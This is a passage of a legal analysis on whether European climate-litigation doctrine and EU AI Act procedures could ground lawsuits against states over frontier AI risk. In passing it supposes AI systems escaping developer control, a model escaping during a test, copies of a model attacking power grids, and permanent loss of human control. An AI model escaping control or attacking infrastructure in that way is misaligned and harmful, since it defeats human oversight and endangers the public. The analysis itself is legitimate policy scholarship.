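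A tonne of CO2 from Bavaria warms the planet as much as any other German tonne and uses up the same national budget. But no law fixed a total for Bavaria, so, unlike in *Neubauer*, high emissions there today would not legally force the Bavarian parliament to impose harsher restrictions later. The complainants could not rely on the duty to protect either, because federal climate law already existed and the judges did not think that missing state laws made the overall protection inadequate.

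The chamber added that a complaint must normally challenge all the emissions a legislature allows, because a single measure can hardly cause a disproportionate burden by itself. Hong reports that the court later applied this rule when it refused to hear a complaint demanding a speed limit on motorways.

The decision on the federal states also gives legislatures an awkward incentive to avoid specific commitments. The federal parliament lost *Neubauer* partly because it had written a temperature goal and yearly limits into a statute, which gave the judges a standard to apply. A state parliament that had made no specific commitments was safe from the same argument.

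## Could the protection of future freedom cover irreversible AI outcomes?

The complainants in *Neubauer* won because the German climate act made harsher restrictions on their freedom after 2030 legally unavoidable. People suing over frontier AI have good reason to copy this argument because it avoids the lenient test under which German judges almost never find a breach of the duty to protect.

In *Die Klimafolgeentscheidungen des BVerfG*, Geiger, then a law student, derives three conditions for the argument from the ruling and the commentary on it. First, science must have established an irreversible danger to something the constitution protects. Second, the law must define the required protection precisely enough for judges to measure the state's precautions against it. Third, if the precautions are too weak, the constitution must compel the state to restrict people's freedom later. Geiger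 applies these conditions to the failed complaints against the federal states, but they also work as a test for AI.

| Element | In *Neubauer* | For frontier AI in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | The climate act fixed how much Germany could emit each year until 2030 | No German statute fixes how much AI development companies may carry out |
| A finite budget | About 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 | Nothing comparable |
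| An irreversible effect | Nobody can remove CO2 from the air on a large scale | Nobody can recall a published model, but a government can still halt other development |
| Later restrictions that the law makes unavoidable | Article 20a requires climate neutrality, so parliament must cut emissions | Parliament may have to protect people, but no law fixes how or when |
| A constitutional yardstick | Article 20a, which parliament had specified with the Paris temperature limit | Life, dignity and democracy, for which parliament has set no tolerable level of AI risk |

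How much these gaps matter depends on the outcome the claimant fears.

### Extinction and loss of control

The freedom argument covers only restrictions that the state imposes, so it would not cover human extinction caused by an AI system, even though extinction would end all freedom. Such a system would be a danger of the same kind as a flood. The claimant would again face the lenient test, and would have to show that extinction is more than a residual risk.

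Invoking future generations doesn't help a claimant much, since nobody can sue on their behalf, although the Federal Constitutional Court considers the duty to protect them even more plausible when a process is irreversible. Extinction also raises a problem that climate change mostly doesn't, because people who never exist will have no rights to violate. A claim on behalf of children already alive is much simpler.

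People might survive a permanent loss of control over AI but lose most of their freedom. AI systems could run the economy and the army, with nobody able to correct them or switch them off, while elections continued without changing anything important. No parliament would have taken that freedom away to meet a constitutional duty, so no legal link would connect today's law to the later loss.

A different passage in *Neubauer* fits this case better. Some complainants had claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living". The judges left open whether this right exists, but in paragraph 114 they suggested it might matter if the state managed to protect people's lives, health and property in a ruined environment while social, cultural and political life became impossible. People who worry about loss of control fear something quite similar, and a claimant could use the passage to argue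 that the Basic Law guarantees more than survival.

A claimant would still probably lose. The judges in Neubauer were discussing catastrophic or even apocalyptic threats, and they found no breach of the state's duty to protect because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law. The government could point to the EU's AI Act in the same way.

### A model that nobody can recall

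A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has already considered a technology that spreads after release. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) held that parliament has a particular duty of care towards genetic engineering, because scientists had not finished assessing its long-term consequences. Legal Planet's *GMOs and German Constitutional Law* (2010) quotes the judges as saying that the consequences may be "difficult to undo". The SPD-Fraktion, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, which had defended the strict rules, reported that the judges thought it hard or impossible to limit the spread of modified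 material after release.

The comparison with published weights is a good one, but this case challenged existing regulation rather than seeking more of it. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the government of the state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged provisions such as a register of the places where modified organisms grow. The judges upheld the rules. They allowed parliament to be cautious but did not require it to be, so the ruling would mainly help a parliament defend a ban on releasing dangerous models if developers challenged it.

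Irreversibility would still help a citizen who sued. Courts usually tell people to wait until a law harms them, but the Federal Constitutional Court lets them complain earlier if nobody can correct the course of events once it has begun (paragraph 108). The court also asks for less evidence, because parliament must take account even of mere indications of serious or irreversible harm if they are sufficiently reliable (paragraph 229). The judges took this duty of care from the 2010 ruling, so it isn't limited to the climate, but they tied it to scientific uncertainty about the environment.

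The freedom argument fails for published models. Unlike a tonne of CO2, a newly published model may add a great deal of danger, or almost none if a similar model is already public. Publication also does not oblige the state to restrict anyone's freedom later.

### Waiting until only emergency measures are left

Suppose companies and public offices come to depend on powerful models, and parliament makes no plan for failures. In 2031 copies of a popular model attack the power grid, and the government orders everyone to stop using it overnight. A tax adviser who relied on it for all her clients' accounts can't meet any deadlines. If parliament had required a fallback in 2027, she would have kept trained staff and lost only a few days. Or suppose thousands of people have a model at home that can help design viruses, and the police want to search every private computer for it.

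This is the closest match to *Neubauer* because the state itself would restrict people's freedom, those people would be alive to complain, and the harshness of the measures would depend on how much time people had to prepare. The climate complainants feared an "emergency stop", and the judges took that fear seriously in paragraph 192. Sulyok writes in *Transforming the Rule of Law in Environmental and Climate Litigation* that governments that delay climate action may later have to declare states of emergency. Early AI rules could also give researchers time to find reliable ways of controlling models, much as early emission cuts gave engineers time to replace petrol cars.

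The court might well approve harsh measures in a real emergency. In November 2021 it upheld curfews and limits on private meetings that parliament had introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. A claimant could argue that lax AI rules today make another lockdown more likely, this time because of an engineered virus.

But the later restrictions are only a prediction, because no duty comparable to the duty to become climate neutral obliges a future parliament to shut down AI systems or search computers. The claimant could reply that the duty to protect life will compel parliament to act once a dangerous model is loose. Yet parliament may choose how to fulfil that duty, for example by stockpiling vaccines or paying for more secure software, so no particular restriction becomes unavoidable.

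Mass surveillance is an especially awkward example. In its 2010 ruling on the storage of telephone and internet data, the court said that the state may not record everything citizens do with their freedom, and that this ban is part of Germany's constitutional identity. If the Basic Law forbids total surveillance even in an emergency, inaction now can't make it legally unavoidable. The judges answered a milder version of this objection in *Neubauer*, explaining that what counts as a reasonable burden will change as the climate gets worse (paragraph 117). That reasoning works for a ban on petrol cars, and perhaps for a register of powerful computers, but is hard to extend to total surveillance.

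The claimant also has no way to measure how close the emergency is. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because the AI Act already uses it to identify the most capable models. But the Act's threshold applies to each model separately, so companies don't draw on a common stock, and engineers keep getting the same abilities out of less computing power. Geiger criticises the Constitutional Court for assigning Germany a share of the world's carbon budget by population, although no law prescribes that method, and then refusing to divide the share among the federal states because no method was prescribed. If he is right, judges can be flexible about how to divide a total, but AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget for them to divide.

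A court could also reject an AI claim as premature and tell the claimant to wait until an emergency law exists. In paragraph 111 of *Neubauer*, the judges rejected part of the claim based on the duty to protect as premature, because the complainants could still challenge a later government ordinance. The AI claimant would reply that by then nobody could reverse the conditions that made the emergency law necessary, and the judges accepted similar reasoning for CO2 (paragraph 130). But although a court can do nothing about CO2 already in the air, it can suspend an emergency law within days.

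Paragraph 194 of *Neubauer* is probably the best passage for a claimant to quote. Under that paragraph, when a law accepts the risk of a serious restriction of fundamental rights, those rights may require parliament to design the law so that the risk stays as small as possible. A claimant could use this argument without an exact budget, but would still need a law that accepts such a risk. A statute that required the authorities to shut down a type of model after, say, five serious incidents would come much closer to *Neubauer*, because each incident would bring the mandatory shutdown nearer, but Germany has no such statute.

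### Could Article 20a cover an engineered pandemic?

Lawyers usually take the "natural foundations of life" in Article 20a to mean the environment that people depend on, such as air, water, soil and climate. The article has also covered animals since 2002. A virus that spreads only among people harms none of these, so it belongs under the right to life.

Article 20a would, however, cover an engineered organism that killed cattle, bees or wheat, because the 2010 ruling shows that it applies to organisms that people design and release. The duty to heed early indications of irreversible harm would then apply directly. A claimant worried about AI-assisted biological weapons should therefore discuss harm to crops and animals as well as to people. Article 20a would still not cover most cyberattacks or most scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

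Even for an organism of this kind, the claimant could not sue on Article 20a alone. She would have to show that her own freedom would later be restricted. She would also need a standard for the court to apply, because courts are not, in principle, supposed to turn the article's open wording into figures (paragraph 207). Parliament has never set a tolerable level of risk for an engineered pandemic.

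The court's worries about short-term politics also apply to AI. But parliament wrote only the environment into Article 20a, and judges who extended it to every long-term danger would be adding a provision parliament never adopted.

### Dignity, democracy and the unamendable core

Human dignity, in Article 1 of the Basic Law, is the most obvious substitute. The state must both respect and protect it, and no other interest can outweigh it. A world in which machines decide how people live, and nobody can overrule them, would arguably violate it. But judges interpret dignity narrowly because it is absolute. If they applied it to a small risk of losing control of AI, they might have to forbid all development that carried that risk. In *Neubauer* some complainants claimed a "right to a future consistent with human dignity", and the court again left open whether such a right exists.

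An argument from democracy is more promising. When the court introduced the idea of spreading freedom over time, in paragraph 122 of Neubauer, it cited its rulings on the euro crisis. Voters had complained that rescue funds and central bank programmes were taking decisions away from the German parliament. In 2011 the court held that the right to vote protects citizens if parliament's present or future powers are in obvious danger of becoming so hollow that it can no longer represent the people's will. A permanent loss of human control over AI would hollow out parliament's powers in this way, and every voter could claim to be affected.

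The voters largely lost those cases, even though parliament had agreed to some of the arrangements they were challenging. With AI, there may be no such decision to challenge. Companies and authorities might hand tasks to AI one after another, for sensible reasons, until people could no longer take back control. A court could reasonably call this a political danger that voters must deal with while they still can. The claim would be much stronger against a specific law, such as one that let an AI system make military decisions that no official could reverse.

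Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids constitutional amendments that affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, including human dignity and democracy. Article 20a is not on the list, so these principles rank higher than the provision on which the court decided *Neubauer*. A claimant could argue that a state which may not abolish democracy by amendment may not lose it through carelessness either. That is a good argument about the constitution's purpose, but the clause limits what parliament may do and does not cover dangers that private companies create.

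None of these provisions gives judges a measurable standard like the Paris target. An AI equivalent might be a statute requiring developers to keep the yearly probability of losing control of a model below one in a million, but nobody knows how to calculate that probability.

### Restrictions now and benefits withheld

Strict AI rules would also restrict freedom, and would do so immediately. A licence requirement for large models would limit the freedom to practise an occupation and probably the freedom of research, which parliament may restrict only to protect other constitutional values. The 2010 ruling suggests that judges would let parliament impose such burdens, but a claimant who wants judges to force parliament to impose them is asking for much more.

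In *Neubauer*, the judges could compare similar restrictions at different times, such as driving a little less now or much less after 2030. AI regulation would restrict developers' freedom now to protect the privacy or safety of mostly other people later. Judges would have to weigh one group's interests against another's, which they normally leave to parliament.

Opponents of regulation could also argue that it risks irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient in 2035 from a cancer that an AI-designed drug could have cured. The patient's case doesn't fit *Neubauer*, because no law makes her death unavoidable and she has no right to other people's inventions. But a claimant who asks judges to accept a prediction of an emergency can hardly object if they also consider predictions about medicine.

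Her best answer is that parliament can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can take back a published model. This is a good reason for caution about publishing dangerous models, but a weaker reason to slow research that a company could stop at any time. It also doesn't help the patient who was waiting for the drug.

### What scholars have written about future generations

German lawyers soon began to discuss whether the ruling applies beyond climate. Gregor Kirchhof, a professor of public and tax law in Augsburg, thinks the judges were looking beyond environmental law and had created a new legal institution. Geiger reports that some authors considered applying it to public debt and social insurance, and describes one such discussion as rather critical. Debt should be an easier case than AI, because economists can measure it and the Basic Law limits new borrowing, so lawyers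 who hesitate over debt will hesitate more over AI.

Behrendt (2024), in *Facing the Future*, offers a broader theory. She finds the court's approach not altogether convincing, partly because it leaves important questions unanswered, and derives duties towards future people from fundamental rights themselves. Everyone who holds a right can demand that others respect it, and on her account this includes people who will hold the right later. If a constitution protects health, the health of future people creates duties now, whatever threatens it, so her theory would cover an engineered virus as well as rising seas. But it departs from the Constitutional Court's view that unborn people have no fundamental rights they could assert, and she expressly sets aside how much weight the interests of future people should have against those of people alive today.

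Sulyok (2024), in *Do we have a right to live unsustainably?*, describes a duty to conserve options, under which each generation should leave the next enough diversity of natural and cultural resources to solve its own problems. A permanent loss of human control over AI would violate the spirit of that duty more than almost anything else, though the duty was conceived with resources in mind. Sulyok also discusses the Maastricht Principles, a non-binding text which argues that human rights treaties contain no time limit and so protect future people equally. She notes that no binding treaty yet obliges states to protect the long-term interests of future generations.

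In her article on the rule of law, Sulyok names AI, alongside nuclear war and pandemics, as a threat to future generations, but she discusses only environmental claims. She mainly argues that courts increasingly stop states from treating future generations arbitrarily. She considers it arbitrary for a state to harm them while fully aware of the catastrophic consequences that robust science has revealed. A government sued over AI would reply that the science on the worst outcomes is not robust.

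A brief search in German found no publication that applies *Neubauer*'s protection of future freedom to AI. The search was too narrow to rule one out, especially in English.

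## How far do EU law and the absence of domestic developers limit national suits?

Even if a Dutch or German judge accepted that frontier AI endangers people's lives and that the state does too little about it, the government could argue that the EU has already settled the rules, leaving member states no power to do more, and that the developers are in the United States or China. These defences are stronger for AI than they were for climate change.

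### Why states may go further on climate than on AI

Every EU law needs a basis in the EU treaties, and that basis largely determines how much freedom member states keep. Most EU environmental laws rest on Article 192 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under Article 193, states may adopt stricter protection than such a law requires, as long as they respect the treaties and notify the European Commission.

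In *Urgenda*, the Dutch state argued that it was bound only by the EU's joint target of a 20 percent emissions cut, which the EU would easily beat with a cut of 26 to 27 percent. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's summary, the Court of Appeal answered that the state "cannot hide behind" the EU target. Since EU law allowed the Netherlands to cut more, the judges could order a 25 percent cut without making the state break EU rules.

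The EU's AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, has the same basis. A developer that complies with the Act should be able to sell its product in all 27 countries, and a stricter Dutch law would defeat that purpose. According to the first recital in the text published by the Council of the European Union, states may not restrict "the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises it. Lawyers call this full harmonisation, meaning that EU legislation covers a matter so completely that member states may not set different rules. Recitals aren't binding, but judges use them to interpret a law.

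Article 114 lets a state introduce a stricter national rule after harmonisation only if the Commission approves it and the state shows both new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and a problem specific to that state. In 2003 the province of Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops. The Commission refused, and in 2007 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the refusal because the province had shown neither new evidence nor a special local problem. A dangerous AI model would pose about as much risk in one member state as in another, so a similar request would probably fail.

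The Act leaves some choices to member states. Under *Recital 37*, reproduced by DATUREX, a state may forbid police uses of live facial recognition that the Act would permit. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images, but according to their recitals, prosecutors may still use national criminal law against the same conduct. National security also remains a matter for each state, although the EU court does not let governments escape EU law just by invoking it.

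A claimant's strongest argument probably concerns the period before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' tests. She could argue that a national licence for dangerous tests would fall outside the area the Act harmonises. But the Act's first recital mentions development, and the Commission would say that the Act already covers this stage for the most capable models. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The EU court would have to decide the question.

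### What the Act requires of frontier developers

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. As Arab 48 explains, developers must test these models for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. Developers who publish a model under an open licence are not exempt. The Act covers every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

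These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

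The Commission acts through its AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and independent testing and went to some of the most advanced developers. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

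The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept the timetable for frontier models' duties but postponed other parts of the Act, mainly because technical standards were late. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A claimant could cite the delay as evidence of the EU's priorities, but it would not show that the EU has left catastrophic risks unregulated.

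### What a national judge may not do

A claimant suing Germany to make it require licences for frontier models would first face the primacy of EU law. Since 1964 the EU Court of Justice has held that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, and since 1970 it has applied this even to national constitutional rights. If the German parliament introduced the licence on a court's orders, a developer could ask another court to set it aside as contrary to EU law.

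A claimant in Germany seeking frontier AI regulation might also lose the constitutional rights on which climate claimants relied. In November 2019, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the complaint of a woman who wanted Google to stop listing a television report about her. The court held that it applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, instead of the rights in the Basic Law, where EU law is fully harmonised. In a second decision published the same day, it kept the Basic Law as its main standard where member states have room to choose. German climate law was in the second category because the EU lets member states go further than it requires.

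For AI, this could prevent the claimant from relying on the duty to protect, the strict language of the CERN decision and Article 20a. The Charter also protects life and human dignity, but the EU Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning, so German judges could not simply read their own case law into it. The Constitutional Court still claims the power to disregard EU law that manifestly exceeds the EU's powers or violates Germany's constitutional identity. It found such an excess in a 2020 case about the European Central Bank's bond purchases, and the Commission opened proceedings against Germany the next year. A claimant in an AI case would have to show that the Act forces Germany to give up something as basic as dignity or democracy, which is hard while Germany can still protect people in other ways.

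A national judge who thinks the AI Act protects people too little can't declare it invalid. The EU court reserved that power to itself in *Foto-Frost* (1987). The Omnibus applies the same principle to AI Office inspections. National judges who authorise an inspection may check whether the measures are excessive, but only the EU court may review the legality of the Office's decision.

Invalidating the AI Act's rules on frontier models would leave Europe with fewer rules, so invalidation helps a claimant only if it removes an exception. In 2011, for example, the EU Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. An AI claimant could in theory attack the Act's exclusion for testing before release in the same way, but she would have to persuade the judges that the Charter requires the EU legislature to cover this stage.

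### Why Carvalho failed

People can also sue in the EU's own courts, but the treaty requires an individual who challenges a law directly to show "direct and individual concern". Since the 1963 *Plaumann* case, individual concern has meant that the law affects her because of characteristics that set her apart from everyone else.

In 2018 the Portuguese forester Armando Carvalho, other members of families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji, and an association of young Sami from Sweden challenged three EU climate laws. They wanted the EU to cut its emissions by 50 to 60 percent instead of 40 percent by 2030. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, accepted that climate change is likely to affect everyone in some way and affects people differently. But it held that this did not distinguish the applicants from everybody else, and dismissed the case in 2019 without considering whether the target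 was adequate.

The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in *Carvalho* on 25 March 2021. The German order in *Neubauer*, dated one day earlier, had admitted complainants who were no more affected than anyone else. Under the EU test, the more people a danger affects, the harder it is for any of them to challenge the law directly. A person who fears an AI catastrophe is in an even weaker position than the Carvalho family, who had already lost trees to forest fires.

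### The Strasbourg presumption

She might then try the European Court of Human Rights. She could not sue the EU there because it has not joined the Convention, so she would have to bring her complaint against Germany or the Netherlands. The government would cite *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), in which Ireland had seized an aircraft leased by a Turkish airline because EU sanctions required it. The court presumes that a state respects the Convention when it carries out an EU obligation that leaves it no choice, since the EU protects human rights about as well as the Convention does. She could rebut this presumption only by showing that the protection in her case was "manifestly deficient".

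The presumption is less useful to a government sued for inaction. Ireland had to seize the aircraft, but the AI Act doesn't require the Netherlands to neglect its emergency plans or vote against stricter rules in Brussels. The presumption would mainly protect a state against complaints that it failed to pass stricter AI laws that the Act forbids.

### References and actions for failure to act

EU judges justify their narrow test partly on the ground that people can challenge EU law through national courts. Any national court may ask the EU court whether an EU law is valid or what it means, and a court of last instance generally must ask if the answer is unclear. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, used this route to challenge Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. When the Irish data protection authority rejected his complaint, he sued, and the Irish High Court referred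 the case to the EU court. In 2015 the EU court invalidated the decision that had allowed the transfers.

An AI claimant could imitate him by sending the German market surveillance authority evidence that a model is dangerous, then suing the authority if it did nothing. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the Commission exclusive powers over frontier developers, but national market surveillance authorities may ask it to use them. The claimant's lawyers would then ask the German court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. A useful question to refer would be whether the Act forbids Germany to set stricter rules for tests before release. If the answer were no, the government could no longer claim that EU law prevented it from setting such rules.

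The Article allows the authority to make a request only where this helps with its own tasks, and never requires it to make one. Schrems could also rely on a right to have the authority examine his own data. The AI claimant has no comparable right concerning a model's general safety, so the German court might dismiss her case without referring a question. The Act's centralised enforcement makes a suit harder still, because it leaves few national decisions on frontier models to challenge.

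Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an applicant can bring an action for failure to act, which asks the EU court to find that an EU institution unlawfully did nothing. The applicant must first call on the institution to act and give it two months. Individuals can bring this action only if the institution owed them a decision addressed to them, or one that would concern them directly and individually. In 1982 the court rejected a case on this ground from Lord Bethell, a British politician who wanted the Commission to act against airlines over high fares. Someone who wanted the Commission to investigate an AI model or propose a new law would fail for the same reason.

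Member states don't have to meet this condition, and they can win when the duty is precise. In 2015 Sweden obtained a ruling that the Commission had broken the law by missing a deadline to define which chemicals disrupt human hormones. The Omnibus sets a similar deadline for the AI Office. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a violation by an AI system whose provider also built the underlying model, it may ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months. A state could sue if the Office did not answer. But the Office could answer by giving reasons for not acting, and a citizen would still need a way to make her government send the request.

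### What "its part" means without a developer

The Dutch Supreme Court held each state partly responsible for climate change and required it to cut emissions from its own territory in proportion to its share. Applied literally to frontier AI, this reasoning would assign no share to a country where nobody trains frontier models. It would therefore excuse nearly every government in Europe, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

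A better reading starts from what each state can control, since under the UN climate treaty behind the Dutch ruling, a country's duties also depend on its capabilities. The judges held in paragraph 5.3.3 that the duty to protect people can include measures to reduce a danger's impact as well as to prevent it. In the Russian mudslide case, the authorities could not stop the mud, but lost because they had neglected the protective dams and failed to warn residents. Likewise, a government can prepare its hospitals even if it can't control an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

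Countries without developers also differ widely in how much control they have over frontier AI. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether to license their export outside the EU. A claimant could fairly argue that the Netherlands has more influence over frontier AI than many countries with a small AI company of their own. But she would be asking judges to direct trade policy towards powerful states, which they are reluctant to do. The Ramstein judgment, for example, left the German government wide discretion in assessing its ally's conduct.

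The EU's power over its market is the strongest answer to a government that says foreign companies are out of reach, because developers must follow the AI Act to sell in Europe. The Netherlands helps to make and enforce those rules, so doing its part would include its work in Brussels. But rules tied to the market don't reach a company that never sells its model in Europe. If such a model escaped during a test in Texas, it could attack a Dutch hospital even though no EU customer had ever used it.

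### What stays in national hands

A claimant can avoid most of the problems with EU law if she asks only for things that her government may still do.

| Power | What the state could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the Council, where EU governments adopt laws | Support stricter rules for frontier models | Only the Commission can propose a law, and no state decides alone |
| Treaty talks | Press for agreed risk thresholds | The EU negotiates on matters that its own AI rules cover |
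| Procurement | Refuse to buy models that outsiders have not tested | Conditions must relate to what the state is buying |
| Data-centre permits | Require strong physical security, or refuse a site | Conditions on the models inside may conflict with the Act |
| Biosecurity | Make sellers of synthetic DNA check orders and customers | Buyers can order from abroad |
| Emergency planning | Prepare for power cuts, hospital failures and epidemics | It reduces the harm but doesn't prevent the attack |

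Claims about emergency planning and biosecurity fit the European case law best. The state acts on its own territory, experts can say what good preparation looks like, and the government doesn't need anyone's permission. Claimants also don't have to prove that AI will cause a disaster, because epidemics can arise naturally too. However, the resulting order would do little about AI itself.

A state can restrict data centres for ordinary planning reasons. In 2022 the Dutch government blocked new permits for the largest data centres for nine months because of the land and electricity they need. A similar ban aimed at dangerous training runs would be harder to defend, since it would restrict the development of AI.

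Votes in the Council matter most and are the hardest to litigate. German judges have occasionally intervened in how the government acts there. In 2016 the Constitutional Court let Germany approve the EU's trade agreement with Canada only if, among other conditions, Germany could end the agreement's provisional application. Those conditions protected democracy and the limits of the EU's powers. An order to vote for stricter AI rules would go much further and could leave ministers unable to compromise.

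Claimants could make a more modest request about enforcement. For AI systems that a company builds on its own model, the Omnibus lets the AI Office ask national authorities to carry out inspections and, if an authority agrees, appoint that authority's experts. A court could ask whether the government has trained anyone the Office could appoint. Training such experts would help the Office, which has few evaluators.

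### France and the United Kingdom

France is home to Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, which has signed the EU's code of practice. A French claimant could therefore point to a domestic developer, although its models are less capable than the leading American ones. This is of limited help to her because the Act binds France as much as the Netherlands, so the French parliament may not impose a stricter safety regime on Mistral when it sells its models in the EU.

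A claimant would do well to examine her government's conduct in Brussels. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed that companies regulate themselves. That position was legal, and the three governments didn't get everything they wanted. But France's opposition would undermine a French minister who told a judge that the EU had prevented France from doing more.

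French judges have also left themselves some room to depart from EU law. In a 2021 case about the storage of telephone and internet data, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, said it could set EU law aside if applying it would leave a constitutional requirement, such as national security or the fight against terrorism, without effective protection. A claimant might try to add protection from AI-assisted attacks to these requirements, but she would be suing a government for doing too little, whereas the government in the 2021 case wanted to do more for security.

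The United Kingdom, by contrast, hosts Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, and its parliament has been free to regulate frontier AI as strictly as it likes since the country left the EU. The government can't argue that EU law prevents stricter rules, and it can't rely on the *Bosphorus* presumption at the European Court of Human Rights. It could argue that DeepMind's American parent company might move the work to California, but it would need evidence that this would happen.

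British claimants face a domestic obstacle instead. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people sue public authorities for failing to act, but it expressly excludes a failure to introduce or pass legislation. Judges can declare an existing statute incompatible with the Convention, but that doesn't help when the complaint is that no statute exists. A claimant would have to find a power that ministers already hold and have failed to use. If she found none, she could argue that she had no effective remedy at home and apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which can hold a state responsible for failing to legislate. The United Kingdom would probably find its inaction harder to justify there than the other European countries compared here, because it has a frontier developer, a state institute that has measured dangerous behaviour, and full power to legislate.

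## Which legal procedures could carry a claim about AI risk?

A claimant has to choose a procedure before any judge considers whether frontier AI is dangerous. According to the International Bar Association's *Model Statute for Proceedings Challenging Government Failure to Act on Climate Change* (2020), many obstacles in climate suits come from rules that lawyers developed for disputes between two parties. These rules work well when a cyclist sues the driver who hit her, but badly when a whole population faces a danger with many causes. European countries have adapted to this problem in different ways.

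| Procedure | Who may sue | What they can attack | Time limit | Main obstacle for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch collective action | A foundation or association acting for other people | Unlawful conduct by the state, including inaction | No short limit while the failure continues | Showing that the organisation represents the people it wants to protect |
| German constitutional complaint | Anyone whose own fundamental rights are at stake | A statute, an official decision, a judgment or, rarely, complete inaction | One year for a statute, one month for a decision or judgment | Parliament and the EU have already legislated on AI |
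| French administrative action | Anyone with a sufficient interest, including associations | A refusal to act, or harm caused by inaction | Usually two months after the refusal | Judges leave general policy and new bills to politicians |
| Belgian civil action | Individuals, and associations that defend human rights | A fault by any public authority, including parliament | Usually five years for damages | Proving fault without an agreed standard |
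| British judicial review | Anyone with a sufficient interest, but only victims can rely on human rights | Decisions and omissions of public authorities | Promptly, and within three months | Nobody can challenge a failure to propose a law on human rights grounds |

### The Dutch collective action

Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation or association sue to protect the similar interests of other people if its articles of association include this aim. Urgenda used an older version, under which organisations could obtain orders and declarations but no damages. A reform that took effect on 1 January 2020 allowed damages claims. Parliament also tightened the conditions for bringing a case, to keep out organisations that mainly wanted to make money.

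The Netherlands Commercial Court's English translation of the reform, *Act on the disposition of collective compensation claims in a collective action*, lists the conditions an organisation must meet to bring a collective action. The organisation needs a supervisory body, enough money and expertise, and a way for the people it represents to take part in decisions. It must also have tried to negotiate, but asking the defendant for talks and waiting two weeks is enough. Under paragraph 6, the court can waive most of the conditions for an organisation that sues for an idealistic purpose and claims no damages. An AI foundation would lose little by giving up damages, because it wants a court order.

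The organisation must enter its summons in a public register within two days, or the court will reject the case. The case then pauses for three months so that other organisations can file claims about the same events. The judges decide only after this pause whether the organisation may sue and whether the claim is plainly without merit.

*Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of the reform for the Dutch government, counted 95 collective actions up to the end of April 2025. Judges had admitted 25 under the lighter test and only 10 under the full one. The early stages are slow, partly because of the three-month pause. No rival organisation had ever used the pause in a case under paragraph 6, so the evaluation suggests letting judges skip it in those cases.

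The lighter test still requires the organisation to be representative. Some judges have counted supporters, while others have asked whether the organisation is suited to speak for the interest at stake. Lawyers and judges whom Rijnhout and colleagues consulted strongly preferred the second approach for idealistic suits, which may concern minorities or people who cannot speak for themselves.

The Dutch Supreme Court has since given the state a better argument for counting an organisation's supporters. The law firm LAGRO (2026) reports that a lower court had accepted the support of "a not insignificant number of persons", but the Supreme Court required support from a sufficiently large part of the whole group the organisation represents, without setting a figure.

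An AI foundation could reply that it represents a general interest, which has no countable group behind it. Osborne Clarke's *Group actions* distinguishes the personal interests of identifiable people from ideological interests, such as those in Greenpeace's suit over nitrogen pollution. But a foundation that relies on the right to life has to speak for the people who hold that right, about 18 million in the Netherlands.

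Organisations already use the procedure for much more than climate change. In April 2026 a foundation of mental-health workers and patients, Stichting Recht op ggz, sued the state over waiting lists. Metro's *De Staat voor het eerst aangeklaagd om lange wachttijden in de ggz* reports that 48,368 people had waited longer than the agreed maximum of 14 weeks, up 35 percent from a year earlier. Like Urgenda, the foundation relies on human rights and sues the state, although insurers and clinics share responsibility. It also has a number for measuring the state's failure, which nobody suing over frontier AI has yet.

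### The German constitutional complaint

The one-year limit was no problem in *Neubauer* because the climate act was still new. It matters much more to someone who wants to challenge an older law as too weak.

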